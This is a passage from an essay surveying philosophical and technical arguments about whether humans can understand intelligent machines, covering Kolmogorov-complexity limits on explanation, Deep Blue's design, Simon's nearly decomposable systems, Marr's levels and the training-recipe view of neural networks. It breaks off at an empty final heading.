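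*Universal probability-free prediction* (Vovk and Pavlovic, 2016) obtains a simple universal predictor in a different way, by dropping the requirement that it always finish its computation. In the paper, a prediction system is an endless list of laws, each of which forbids certain observations. Someone willing to make at most N mistakes uses the first N laws and predicts whatever they do not forbid. The paper merges all such systems into one. The first system's laws take every second place on the merged list, the second system's every fourth, the third system's every eighth, and so on. Someone using the merged list can forbid everything the third system forbids, but must allow about eight times as many mistakes. The construction takes only a few lines. But a computer can only list the forbidden observations one after another, and it may never be able to establish that a given observation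 is not forbidden, so a person waiting for a prediction would not know when to stop.

The original argument regains some force for real machines, because they have to answer in time. Flipping a bit is almost instant, so generating each bit of the opposite sequence takes about as long as the predictor takes to guess it. Legg points out that his theorem therefore still holds for measures of complexity that include running time. A predictor that has one second for each guess will never learn some patterns that are about as simple as itself and take about a second per bit to generate. An opponent with a copy of the predictor can produce these patterns on purpose. Spammers do something similar when they test messages on a copy of a filter until one gets through.

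When a pattern takes far less time to generate than is available for each guess, a short program can again succeed by trying every possibility. Such a search is rarely feasible, so a practical predictor has to search more cleverly or start with useful knowledge built in. Built-in knowledge takes up space, which may be one reason why capable systems are large. But none of these theorems establishes how much built-in knowledge a machine needs to cope with the real world, or whether people could understand that much. Legg ends by suggesting that theorists restrict both the predictors and the programs that generate the sequences, which he expects to be a much more difficult problem.

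His predictors also differ from the trained networks that puzzle people today. A predictor is a learning method that takes the whole history of the data as input, and its complexity is the length of its program before it has seen any data. The closest counterpart in modern AI is the training program, which people already understand, rather than the opaque network it produces. A simple learning method can end up in a complicated state after processing millions of documents. So even if the theorem applied to ordinary environments, it would imply that training programs have to be complicated, but would not explain why trained networks are opaque.

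### Accurate explanations of single decisions

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes two claims about the decisions of advanced trained AI systems. The first, unexplainability, is that for certain decisions nobody can give an explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that for certain decisions no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. As he defines them, the two claims are almost the same, but he bases the first on how long an accurate explanation must be and the second on how much a person can take in.

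He illustrates unexplainability with a neural network that uses 100 facts about each applicant to decide on mortgage applications. The bank could explain a refusal by handing over all 100 facts and all the weights, but this would be useless to the applicant. It could instead mention only the one or two most important facts, but he argues that this would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and a decision based on only the top two might have been different.

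He then generalises with a counting argument. An explanation is useful only if it is simpler than the complete model, yet it must keep all the information relevant to the decision. He treats this as a problem of lossless compression, which means shortening a file so that a computer can restore it exactly. Any combination of model and data corresponds to a whole number. There are more strings of a given length than shorter strings, so no method can shorten all of them. He concludes that some decisions have no explanation shorter than the model. A system could avoid the problem by making only decisions it can explain, but then it would not always make the best decision.

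The mortgage example doesn't establish as much as he needs, because a fact can enter into a calculation without affecting the outcome. Suppose the network gives points for each fact and the bank lends to anyone with at least 50. An applicant's income and repayment record come to −20 points, and the other 98 facts can add at most 60 between them. The total can't exceed 40, so income and repayment record determine the refusal, and the bank can give them as a completely accurate reason for it. The bank hasn't told the applicant the exact score, but the applicant asked about the refusal. If the two facts had come to 20 points instead, the total could have been as high as 80 and the other facts would have mattered. Real networks combine facts in more complicated ways, but the test is still whether the decision would stay the same whatever the other 98 facts were.

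The counting argument has a similar gap. It proves that some strings have no shorter form, but not that the models and decisions of any actual AI system are among them. Yampolskiy claims only that "certain" decisions are unexplainable, and he accepts that a system for playing noughts and crosses is fully explainable. This limited claim would be enough for a defender of Dyson if it held for every advanced system, because even one decision with no comprehensible explanation would rule out complete understanding of the system. But to prove that every advanced system makes such a decision, someone would have to connect intelligence with incompressibility. The counting argument doesn't make that connection, since it applies equally to a table of random numbers.

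He also gives an example of an explanation that isn't a compressed model. A superhuman chess program could explain why it sacrificed its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. This is a completely accurate reason why the move was good, and it includes none of the program's weights. Someone who wanted to know how the program found the move would need a different explanation. The proof might also be too long to check, because it has to cover every reply by the opponent. With two possible replies at each of 11 turns, there are 2,048 lines of play. How long an explanation has to be therefore depends on the position and what the person wants to know, as well as the size of the program.

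Yampolskiy argues for incomprehensibility mainly from differences in ability between people. Universities test applicants because some subjects are beyond some students, and parents give small children simplified answers about where babies come from. He expects a larger gap between a superintelligent machine and the cleverest adult. He writes that nobody has ever scored above 250 on an IQ test, so any concept that required more than that would be out of reach. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), he contrasts a human short-term memory of perhaps seven items with a system that handles a million variables at once. He allows that people can do more by writing things down and using computers, but thinks a significant gap will remain.

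This analogy is plausible but unproven. He could hardly give an example of a concept that no human can understand, so the evidence would have to be indirect. For example, other machines might be able to use a machine's explanations to predict its decisions, while people with good tools and plenty of time kept failing. In the same interview, he concedes that an explanation which leaves out one unimportant variable may be good enough, but he expects such explanations to leave out a larger share of each decision as the gap in intelligence grows. The demand for 100% accuracy does not address how much an explanation can leave out and still be useful.

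### Explanations as simpler functions

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, formalizes the conflict between simplicity and accuracy. He treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs. An explanation is another function g that approximates f, and it counts as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity is at most some limit k. The error of g is how much its outputs differ from those of f, either on average or in the worst case.

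His complexity gap theorem states that if g is significantly simpler than f, they give different outputs for at least one input. This is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity. If g agreed with f everywhere, the short program for g would also compute f, so f would be no more complex than g. The theorem also guarantees only one disagreement, which might be on one input in a trillion and might never come up.

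Rao concludes that nobody can perfectly explain a model with "a simpler representation than the model itself". This is true only if "the model itself" means the shortest program for the function. A network with a billion weights could compute a function that has a very short program. If it had learned to add whole numbers perfectly, for instance, the ordinary rule for addition would match it on every input, and so would be a perfect explanation in Rao's sense. But the network might add by a different method, and we would learn nothing about that method from the rule. Rao defines an explanation as a function with nearly the same outputs, which leaves out how the system works, and that is usually what people want to know.

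To find out how large the error must be, Rao considers functions that give a random yes or no for each string of n bits, so that the full table of answers takes 2ⁿ bits. He overstates his result when he says that an explanation even slightly shorter than this table is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. A table with the correct answers for the first 60% of inputs and "no" for the rest takes only about 60% of the space and is wrong on about 20% of the inputs. His proof works only for explanations of up to about 18% of the table's length. The corrected result still implies that nobody can explain a random function briefly and accurately. But nobody can learn a random function from examples either, because the answers already seen are no guide to the next one. A network that does well on cases it was not trained on must have picked up some regularity that a random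 function lacks.

Rao also considers functions whose output changes only gradually as the input changes. Such a function can be described by dividing the space of inputs into small cells and listing one value for each cell. With ten divisions along each dimension, two inputs give 100 cells and 100 inputs give 10¹⁰⁰. He takes this as a reason why systems with many inputs are so hard to explain. This method works for any gradually changing function, but particular functions may have much shorter descriptions. The average of 100 numbers, for example, changes gradually with its 100 inputs and can be described exactly in one line. Rao also offers a lower limit on the error, but it can't hold for every gradually changing function, since this one-line description has no error.

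He usefully distinguishes global explanations, which have to match the system on all inputs, from local ones, which have to match it only on inputs close to a particular case. A local explanation is never harder to find, because a global explanation also works locally. He also claims that the complexity of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the size of the neighbourhood. His proof holds for neighbourhoods so small that the output hardly changes within them. A single number is enough there, and it takes about seven bits if scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. In a larger neighbourhood, the explanation would need a different value for each part. His program is supposed to return the right one, but he doesn't count the space needed to store all the values.

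Even where the proof works, it yields a poor explanation. "Applicants like you score about 0.3" is simple and, in a small enough neighbourhood, accurate, but the applicant can't learn from it what lowered the score or how to raise it. A function can therefore meet both of Rao's conditions and explain nothing. Conversely, a chess proof can explain a move without approximating the program that chose it.

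Rao applies his results to regulation, arguing that no set of rules can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations humans can interpret, and negligible error. If "unrestricted" allows functions of any complexity, this follows from the complexity gap, because any limit on what counts as interpretable will exclude some functions. But this does not establish which useful systems exceed the limit. For a given system, researchers could try to measure how quickly the error falls as they allow longer explanations. If a short explanation removed nearly all the error, the impossibility of a perfect short one would hardly matter in practice.

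### Length and difficulty

All these arguments use the length of a thing's description to measure how hard it is to understand. Yampolskiy himself quotes a paper by Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues that distinguishes the two, because Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information something contains, not how difficult it is to understand. A telephone directory for a large city contains millions of digits that follow no rule, so nobody can shorten it by much without losing numbers, but anyone who can read understands how it works. The self-taught game player is the reverse case, since a short program can reproduce a network that nobody can explain.

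The directory is easy to understand because each entry is independent of the others. A reader can look up one number, check it and ignore the rest. A network of the same length would be much harder to understand if its weights depended on one another as closely as Hayek thought mental processes do. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't distinguish between these cases.

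## The view that intelligence can be understood, though today's trained systems are not

Many people agree with Dyson that engineers can build things they don't understand, and accept that today's networks are opaque, but deny that intelligent systems have to be. In their view, the opacity comes from training, which improves a network's performance whether or not people can follow the result. A designer who worked from a theory of intelligence might build a machine with the same abilities and know what each part was for.

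John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought intelligence could be understood. In a set of lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) wrote that understanding intelligence is a difficult scientific problem, but that scientists have solved many such problems. He wanted to state knowledge in formal logic so that a program could reason from it. He wrote that if this approach reached human-level AI, people would also have learned how to represent the information a machine needs to achieve its goals. A system that learned or evolved might perform as well without giving people that understanding.

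### Simple principles or special cases

Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, ask how far efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles, as in physics, and how far they are a collection of solutions to special cases. They place McCarthy near the simple-principles end. He expected a compact theory, followed by a large but more ordinary engineering effort. In *The Real Computer Revolution* (1979), he said that human-level AI would take "1.7 Einsteins and .3 of the Manhattan Project", and that the Einstein had better come first. The version that Salamon and colleagues quote adds two Maxwells and five Faradays. At the other end are the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who compared the human mind to a Swiss army knife, a collection of separate tools, each evolved for a particular problem.

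Dyson may be wrong even if Cosmides and Tooby are right. People could learn ten thousand independent tricks one at a time, like entries in a telephone directory, so defending the third law requires the tricks to be interdependent as well as numerous.

Salamon and colleagues start their case for simple principles with learning algorithms modelled on Solomonoff induction, which fit easily into 100 lines of code but need unlimited computing power. Another short algorithm, by Marcus Hutter, searches for fast ways to solve a given class of problems. Its running time is within a factor of five of the best that anyone could prove possible, plus a fixed delay that makes it useless in practice. These examples show that simple general methods exist, but Salamon and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show whether any efficient ones do.

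The No Free Lunch theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready limit such methods without ruling them out. Suppose a learner has seen the first three bits of a four-bit sequence, all 0. If all 16 possible sequences are equally likely, the fourth bit is as likely to be 1 as 0, and no method of guessing does better than any other. A learner can do better only if some sequences are more common than others and its guesses favour those. Salamon and colleagues infer that a general intelligence can exist only if the many tasks it handles share some regularities. Whether the principles of intelligence are simple therefore depends partly on how many separate regularities a learner needs to exploit, which the theorems don't determine.

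Their other evidence comes from biology. If intelligence depended on a few general principles, evolution could increase it by adding copies of structures that already worked. If it were a collection of special cases, each new ability would have to evolve separately, just as no simple edit to the first half of a telephone directory would produce the numbers in the second half. Brain size does correlate with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. Complex learning also evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, which suggests that it was fairly easy to evolve from their common ancestor. Salamon and colleagues note that the first nervous systems may be an exception. They may have required a very unlikely coincidence, which we would find in our past however rare it was, because we wouldn't exist without it.

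The evidence from brain size is weaker than it looks. A larger brain might be more capable because it has room for more learned special cases. Engineers have made artificial networks much more capable by building larger ones and training them on more data, yet nobody can tell from the weights how the resulting networks work. If adding more of the same material increases intelligence, the recipe may be simple, but the finished system can still be complex.

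Salamon and colleagues conclude that the evidence, which they call extremely preliminary, "weakly" suggests that methods for designing intelligent systems may be relatively intelligible. They expected that if AI design was hard to understand, progress would be gradual and rely on black-box technologies. Engineers have since relied heavily on black-box technologies, which by their reasoning is some evidence against their conclusion. But engineers may have done so only because training was easier.

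### Four reasons to expect an explanation

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more confident case in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the institute where Salamon and Rayhawk worked, and Soares is its president, so the two arguments are not fully independent. In a shorter piece in the same supplement, *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, they answer "Probably."

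Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the history of science. Many scientists once believed that chemistry and physics could never explain life, and as late as 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were returning to the idea of a "vital principle". They think people too readily conclude that what is mysterious now will always be mysterious. This record is a good reason to distrust a claim that something is impossible when its only support is that nobody understands the thing yet. It wouldn't count against a proof, such as Turing's proof about the halting problem, but Dyson doesn't offer one.

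Yudkowsky and Soares also point to regularity. Early humans could have guessed that fire, unlike last week's lottery numbers, had an explanation, because it burned in much the same way everywhere. Similarly, much the same genes built the brains of people who chipped handaxes and people who designed nuclear reactors. Evolution did not need to add a special brain region for reactors, so they infer that some underlying pattern works across many tasks.

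There seems to be a pattern, but it may not be a simple one. Salamon and colleagues discuss the idea that people handle new problems by reusing abilities that evolved for old ones, for example by picturing an abstract idea as a visible object. On this view, a person who struggles with long mental arithmetic is using abilities that evolved for something else. People could design a reactor with such specialised abilities if they could combine them in enough ways. Culture also contributed a great deal, since no one person invented the mathematics and engineering that a reactor requires.

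Yudkowsky and Soares also argue from the gap between two kinds of explanation that people already have. Neuroscientists know a lot about single neurons, and anyone can explain that Bob went to the shop alone because he was angry with Alice. People know much less about the computations in between. Their evidence that this middle level exists is that people are more predictable than the best formal models of the brain can yet account for. They note that your mother, for example, can predict your behaviour better than these models can.

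A mother, however, makes her predictions with a brain about as complex as her child's, and she probably can't explain how she does it. Her success doesn't imply that a scientist could write down a short account. Amnesiac patients who tell the same joke, word for word, on several occasions are a better example. Their surroundings and the state of their brains must differ a little each time, so the joke can't depend on every detail. Some of the mechanism must be stable, though it could still be complicated.

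People who hold this view mainly argue that researchers have already worked out part of a theory of intelligence, including how to weigh evidence. Suppose a farmer whose crop has failed suspects a neighbour of witchcraft. Witchcraft would fit any of 100 kinds of failure equally well, so it gives each a probability of 1%. A theory about a particular fungus gives a probability of 90% to the kind that occurred. The likelihood ratio, which compares how strongly the two theories predicted the evidence, is 0.90/0.01 = 90 in favour of the fungus.

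Minimum message length also takes simplicity into account. It adds the bits needed to state a theory to the bits needed to describe the evidence using that theory, and the best theory has the smallest total. A likelihood ratio of 90 saves log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits. Ten failures of the same kind save about 65 bits, so the fungus theory is better even if it takes up to 65 more bits to state than the witchcraft theory. This gives an exact meaning to the complaint that witchcraft explains nothing because it can explain anything.

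Ideas like these are an advance in understanding, and they apply to any reasoner, brain or machine. But they describe how to judge theories once someone has thought of them. A reasoner with limited time also has to find a good theory among an enormous number of bad ones, and that search may be a large part of intelligence.

### Fire and embers

Yudkowsky and Soares use a burning log to answer the objection that minds are too messy to understand. No two logs burn alike, and we may never be able to predict which fragment of wood will become the first ember to float west. But people now know what fire is and why it happens, and they can make and control it. An ancient philosopher who studied the embers and concluded that fire was beyond understanding would have been wrong. Our understanding of fire is close to what Hayek called an explanation of the principle, in which someone knows the kind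 of mechanism at work but can't derive its particular details.

How reassuring this is depends on what someone needs to know. A general theory of combustion is enough to design a stove, but someone with a thatched roof may care a great deal about a single ember. Yudkowsky and Soares set a higher standard with the example of a car's differential, the gears that let its wheels turn at different speeds. A mechanic's model precisely predicts how the gears turn while their teeth interlock. It doesn't cover what happens when the teeth wear down, but the mechanic can tell when it applies. Nobody has an account of a whole language model that is as precise and has such clear limits.

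Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a large language model might have no complete and short description, because it has so many weights that the machinery behind a single behaviour might occur in a thousand different places, for many unrelated reasons. They allow that ChatGPT might remain hard to understand after decades of study, though they maintain that it works for reasons and that people might understand it one day. Their view that intelligence can be understood doesn't depend on this, because one mind being messy doesn't prove that every mind has to be.

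### Deep Blue

Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is a possible counterexample to Dyson's law. Yudkowsky and Soares describe it as a fully understood AI with superhuman ability in one domain.

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, explain how the machine they designed chose its moves. It looked ahead through possible moves and replies, scored each position where it stopped, and worked backwards, assuming each player would choose the best move available. Suppose one move allows the opponent two replies, which lead to scores of +3 and −5, while another allows replies that lead to +1 and 0. The opponent would choose −5 after the first move and 0 after the second, so Deep Blue would play the second. During long searches in the 1997 match, it examined an average of 126 million positions a second. In three minutes it could follow every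 line of play for about twelve moves, counting both players' moves, and it followed some lines much further.

The score of a position was essentially a sum of values for about 8,000 features. For instance, one table assigned values to rooks based on five facts about each column of the board, such as whether an enemy pawn stood on it and how close it was to the centre. These facts made 192 combinations, each with its own value. A chess player can read an entry in this table and see why it is there.

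People chose or tuned Deep Blue's features and values by hand, with a few exceptions. An automated comparison showed that the designers had set the values for pawns sheltering the king too low, so they raised them before the match. Deep Blue also favoured opening moves that had done well in a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games.

The designers played chess far less well than their machine. Campbell, the team's best player, told Spicer in *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006) that he had reached expert level, which is below master. Hsu, in *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, admits that he knew "close to nothing" about the game. People can therefore understand how a machine works without being able to do what it does. This counts against the intuition behind Pugh's saying, at least when the machine's advantage comes mostly from speed.

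Defenders of the third law can reply that Deep Blue was not intelligent in the relevant sense. Chung-Jen Tan, who managed the project, told Horgan that it was "not AI" in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, an interview after Kasparov won an earlier match in 1996. Tan said that people call a problem AI until they understand it and can reduce it to computation. If Dyson used the word "intelligent" that way, the third law would be true by definition, because people would stop calling a machine intelligent once they understood it. But Campbell later told New (2016), in *5 Q's for Murray Campbell, Distinguished Research Staff Member at IBM*, that Deep Blue did combine AI technologies with large-scale computing.

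A fairer objection is that Deep Blue could only play chess. This standard isn't circular, because anyone can check how many different tasks a machine can do without knowing whether people understand it. If Dyson's law is about general intelligence, Deep Blue doesn't refute it, but then the law no longer rules out understandable machines that are superhuman at one task.

Another reply is that the designers understood Deep Blue's method but couldn't foresee its results. When an IBM spokeswoman suggested that the team explain some of Deep Blue's moves, Campbell told Horgan that this was hard because each one came from a search of something like 20 billion moves. A person who checked one of these a second would need more than 600 years, and might still arrive at a different move because small differences in timing between the processors could change the result.

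Nobody completely understood Deep Blue in the sense of being able to derive its every move from the design, but its designers could explain things that the makers of a trained network usually can't. They knew what each step of the search was for, and they could trace some odd behaviour to its cause. Kasparov took one puzzling sacrifice as a sign of human intelligence. According to the magazine *Distillations*, Campbell later revealed that it was a glitch: a safeguard had made the program move when it had not worked out the best move.

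Designed programs can be harder to learn from than this, so training is not the only source of opacity. Michie (1985) describes a chess program by Ken Thompson that looked up answers in an enormous table computed in advance, and calls the result "inscrutable to human users". Deep Blue used tables of this kind for positions with five or fewer pieces. Each entry recorded only whether a position was lost, not why. The method for making the table is easy to understand, but someone who reads the table may never learn why one position is lost and a similar one isn't.

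### What general principles leave out

The most serious objection to this position is that its general principles may be true and still explain little about any particular system. The likelihood ratio applies to every good reasoner, but we can't use it to find out what a language model has learned about tax law or where the network stores that knowledge. Deep Blue needed about 8,000 features to assess positions in chess, a single game with fixed rules. A machine that could deal with ordinary life would presumably need to know far more. If it learned most of this from experience, it might be as opaque as today's neural networks, however well its designers understood the learning method.

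McCarthy's approach was meant to avoid this problem by keeping a machine's knowledge in separate statements that people could read. There might be millions of them, but a person could look up any one and ask what followed from it. However, McCarthy (2004) did not think human-level AI would come from adding more axioms of the same kind to Cyc, a large collection of hand-written common-sense knowledge, or from building larger neural networks. He thought it would most likely require fundamental new ideas, and guessed that it would take between five and 500 years.

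Nobody has yet built a general intelligence by hand. In 1979, McCarthy admitted that robots still couldn't assemble an electronics kit, which he had expected them to do within a couple of years of 1965. Joseph Hoane, a Deep Blue programmer, told Horgan that techniques meant to mimic human judgement had "failed miserably". Campbell said in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) that machine learning had driven most of the huge gains in AI since 1997. This fits what the computer scientist Richard Sutton calls the "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat methods based on human knowledge.

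Yudkowsky and Soares accept that years of attempts to understand intelligence hit dead ends, and that people are nowhere near a mature theory. They can fairly reply that these failures don't prove the task impossible, since chemistry also took a long time to replace alchemy. But their claim is about what is possible in principle. Even if it is true, people could still build general intelligences for decades without understanding any of them.

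## The view that partial or practical understanding is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people could in principle understand an intelligent system. Other writers doubt that anyone needs to understand one completely, which seems to be the sense Dyson has in mind. Some say that understanding comes in parts and degrees, so a person can really understand a machine while knowing nothing about much of what goes on inside it. Others say that people want understanding in order to do something, and can often do it with very little understanding. Both answers are consistent with Dyson's law if "understand" means complete understanding, but they count against his conclusion that people who can't fully understand a machine have only faith to rely on.

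### The principle and the detail

Hayek thought that no explanation covers everything about a particular event, because an explanation applies to a class of events and accounts only for what they have in common. A more complicated model reproduces more of each case but fits fewer cases. Explanations of the principle, such as the general account of fire, are at the simple end. Hayek contrasted them with explanations of the detail, though he regarded the difference as one of degree.

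Many people know how clockwork turns a pair of hands at a constant speed. That is an explanation of the principle, and even a clockmaker who has it can't say exactly how fast a new clock will run before building it. It is easy to add details to the model until it matches a particular clock, but not to do the same for an ocean wave. Hayek thought people might know everything about how waves form and travel but would probably never predict the shape of one wave at a given place and moment, because too many variables affect it.

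An explanation of the principle can still rule things out. *F. A. Hayek, Complexity Pioneer* (Lovasz, 2023) discusses a 1955 paper in which Hayek held that predictions about complex systems can only be negative, telling us what not to expect. Such predictions can be valuable. An engineer who knows that a language model has no connection to the internet can be sure it won't send an email, whatever its weights are. But some principles rule out very little. "Training changes the weights to reduce the error" is true of nearly every neural network, and it rules out hardly any behaviour that a designer might worry about.

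### Systems with nearly separate parts

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, gave a reason in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) why people can often understand more than the principle suggests. He observed that complex systems usually consist of parts made of smaller parts, and that interactions within a part are usually much stronger than those between parts. He called such systems nearly decomposable.

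His example is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles all start at different temperatures, those in the same room will be at almost the same temperature after several hours, but the rooms will still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly one temperature. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run is affected only by their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the long-run changes.

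This greatly reduces what a person has to think about. If there are ten rooms of ten cubicles, the 100 cubicles form 4,950 pairs, and heat might flow between the cubicles in any pair. Someone who treats the rooms separately has to consider only 45 pairs of cubicles within each room and 45 pairs of rooms, or 495 pairs in all. Simon expressed the condition as a table of the rates at which heat flows between cubicles. All the large numbers lie in blocks, one for each room, and no number outside the blocks exceeds some small value ε. The smaller ε is, the less accuracy a person loses by studying one room at a time.

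Hayek's claim that nobody can explain one mental process without explaining all the rest is in effect a claim that ε is large for minds. For the telephone directory from an earlier section, ε is zero.

Simon used a parable to explain why nearly decomposable systems should be common. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts each, and put down their work whenever the telephone rings. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora puts together stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes a watch from ten of the larger units. That takes 111 small assemblies, but when he is interrupted, he loses only the one he is working on.

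Suppose that there is a probability p = 0.01 of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Hora will finish a unit of ten without interruption about nine times in ten, because 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90. Tempus will finish a watch about once in 23,000 attempts. Let S(k) be the average number of steps it takes to get k parts together, counting the wasted ones. To reach k parts, a watchmaker must first reach k − 1 and then take one more step, which succeeds with probability 1 − p. If it fails, he starts again from nothing. It takes 1/(1 − p) such attempts on average, so:

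S(k) = (S(k − 1) + 1)/(1 − p), with S(0) = 0

This gives S(k) = ((1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1)/p. Hora needs about 10.57 steps for each unit of ten, or 1,174 for a watch, while Tempus needs 2,316,257, so Hora is nearly 2,000 times as fast. Simon's figure was about 4,000, which Saltzer (1996) corrects with this calculation in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*. The mistake doesn't affect Simon's conclusion that complex things evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms to build on. Of all possible complex systems, those made of such parts are the ones that have had time to evolve.

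If that is right, nature tends to produce systems that people can study piece by piece. But Simon also considered another explanation, that complex systems without separable parts might largely escape our observation and understanding. The world would then look more orderly than it is because we overlook those systems. Saltzer lists the weather and a chart of who knows whom, for everyone on Earth, as large systems that don't really have separable parts.

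The parable also gives no reason to expect separate parts in a trained network. Hora's method works better because Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart when he is interrupted. A half-trained network doesn't fall apart when training stops, since each step changes all the weights slightly and leaves a complete network that works a little better than before. Training may favour separate parts for some other reason, but researchers have to test this, for instance by altering one part and measuring the effect on the others.

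The answer determines whether people can check a partial explanation. Another of Simon's examples is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicked at its correct setting. Simon used the safe to illustrate problem solving, but it also fits the study of a network. An experiment works like a click if it confirms an account of one part regardless of what the other parts are doing. If every part depended strongly on every other, researchers might get no such confirmation until their account of the whole network was right.

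### Levels of description and useful falsehoods

A system may also have levels of description that a person can study separately, even when its physical parts are hard to separate. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), the British neuroscientist David Marr described four "nearly independent" levels for the study of the nervous system. His book *Vision* (1982) reduced them to three. The computational level concerns what a system works out and why. The algorithmic level concerns the steps it takes, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

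A shop till, for example, adds up prices because customers should pay the total. It might add in decimal, carrying digits from right to left, or in binary, and it might contain gears or transistors. Somebody who knows all about the transistors but has never heard of addition has missed the most important fact about the till. Marr made a similar point about the brain, in a passage that the University of Basel's *Blueprints of the Mind* quotes. He said that studying perception only through neurons is like studying bird flight only through feathers. We need aerodynamics to see why feathers and wings have the shapes they do.

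Designers can inspect every weight in a trained network, so it isn't opaque at Marr's lowest level, implementation. They also know what training rewarded, which seems to give them the highest level, the goal of the computation. They mostly lack the level in between, the algorithm the network uses. Describing the gap this way is more precise than saying "nobody understands it", and it makes the task of understanding the network look less hopeless.

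But designers can be wrong even about the highest level. Marr thought that what a system computes follows from the problem to be solved. That is reasonable for a till, because somebody designed it to add. A network that learned from examples may have solved a different problem that has the same answers on those examples. If every photograph of a wolf in the training set has snow in it, a network can do well by detecting snow. Its designers would wrongly believe that it detects wolves, because that is what they rewarded it for.

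Some philosophers of science go further and argue that an account can give real understanding even if parts of it are false. Catherine Elgin, Angela Potochnik and Henk de Regt each defended a version of this view in a book published in 2017. The usual example is the ideal gas law, under which the pressure of a gas multiplied by its volume is proportional to its temperature. The standard derivation assumes that molecules take up no space and don't attract one another. No real gas is like that, but physicists learn a great deal from the law.

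Elgin calls such devices "felicitous falsehoods". The ideal gas model leaves out the size of molecules and the forces between them, which makes it easier to see a pattern that real gases nearly follow. Potochnik emphasises that the world contains far more causes than anyone can think about at once, so scientists have good reason to keep their simplifications permanently and to choose different ones for different purposes. For de Regt, understanding is partly a skill, and scientists find a theory intelligible when they can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation. For example, someone who understands the gas law can tell immediately that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside.

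On this view, an account of a network that ignored most of its weights could still provide understanding, and it wouldn't be inferior to a complete account. Much of physics relies on similar simplifications, but physicists also know where they fail. The ideal gas law, for example, works well for thin gases and badly for a gas about to condense. An idealised account of a network is much less useful if nobody can say which inputs it doesn't cover.

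### The training recipe and the trained network

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a few quantities will describe networks and brains as well as temperature and pressure describe a gas. The atoms of a gas are all alike and any effect of their past soon disappears, but each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that in effect goes back to the animal's birth. They suggest trying to understand the architecture (how the units are connected), the objective (the measure of error that training reduces) and the learning rule (how training changes the weights) instead. Someone who knows these can build variants for new tasks. All three fit into a few short equations, whereas the learned weights may have no compact description at all.

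Their main reason is that a capable network has to store many facts about the world that don't follow from anything simpler. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people can recognise about 30,000 kinds of object. Storing just a kilobyte about each, roughly a paragraph, would take 30 megabytes, or some fifty novels. A system that can do many things should therefore be harder to compress than one that can only play Go or only label photographs.

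They also cite attempts to shrink real networks. As of 2019, researchers could not readily reduce networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller versions were no easier to read. In Go, they expect that however many useful rules a player has learned, the remaining ones would still add a lot. This may be why instruction books have never fully captured how to play the game well.

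The two examples don't support the same conclusion. A long list of facts about balloons could still be as easy to understand as a telephone directory. But a self-taught Go program starts with only the rules, which fit on a page, so odd facts about the world can't be what makes its network hard to understand. The difficulty must have more to do with how the network combines what it has learned, which Lillicrap and Kording's argument about incompressible facts doesn't explain.

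Some evidence also suggests that learning can make a network simpler. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time to have only memorised its training examples, then suddenly does well on new ones. Measures of the network's internal complexity usually fall at about the same time, as though a shorter general method had replaced a long list of answers. People may not be able to follow the shorter method, but the finding is evidence against the assumption that learned weights must be an incompressible record of the data.

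Lillicrap and Kording don't make that assumption outright, since they allow that people may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. To pass the demanding test they propose, the language would have to let someone write a program that constructs a good Go player directly, without training it.

In the meantime, their advice suits some people better than others. Suppose a bank uses identical code to train two networks to assess mortgage applications. One learns from honest records, and the other from records that a clerk has altered to favour his friends. The networks share an architecture, objective and learning rule, so even complete knowledge of all three won't reveal which network is corrupt. The bank has to examine the data or the trained networks. Examining the data is difficult too. Lillicrap and Kording point out that a person could read out every label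 in a training set to someone else without either of them grasping the whole.

So the recipe explains the principle. A researcher who knows the recipe understands how such networks come about and how to build a better one. Lillicrap and Kording similarly recommend that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works. That advice is reasonable for neuroscientists, but not for a designer who has to predict what a particular network will do, because its behavior depends on its weights.

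### Relying on what nobody can explain

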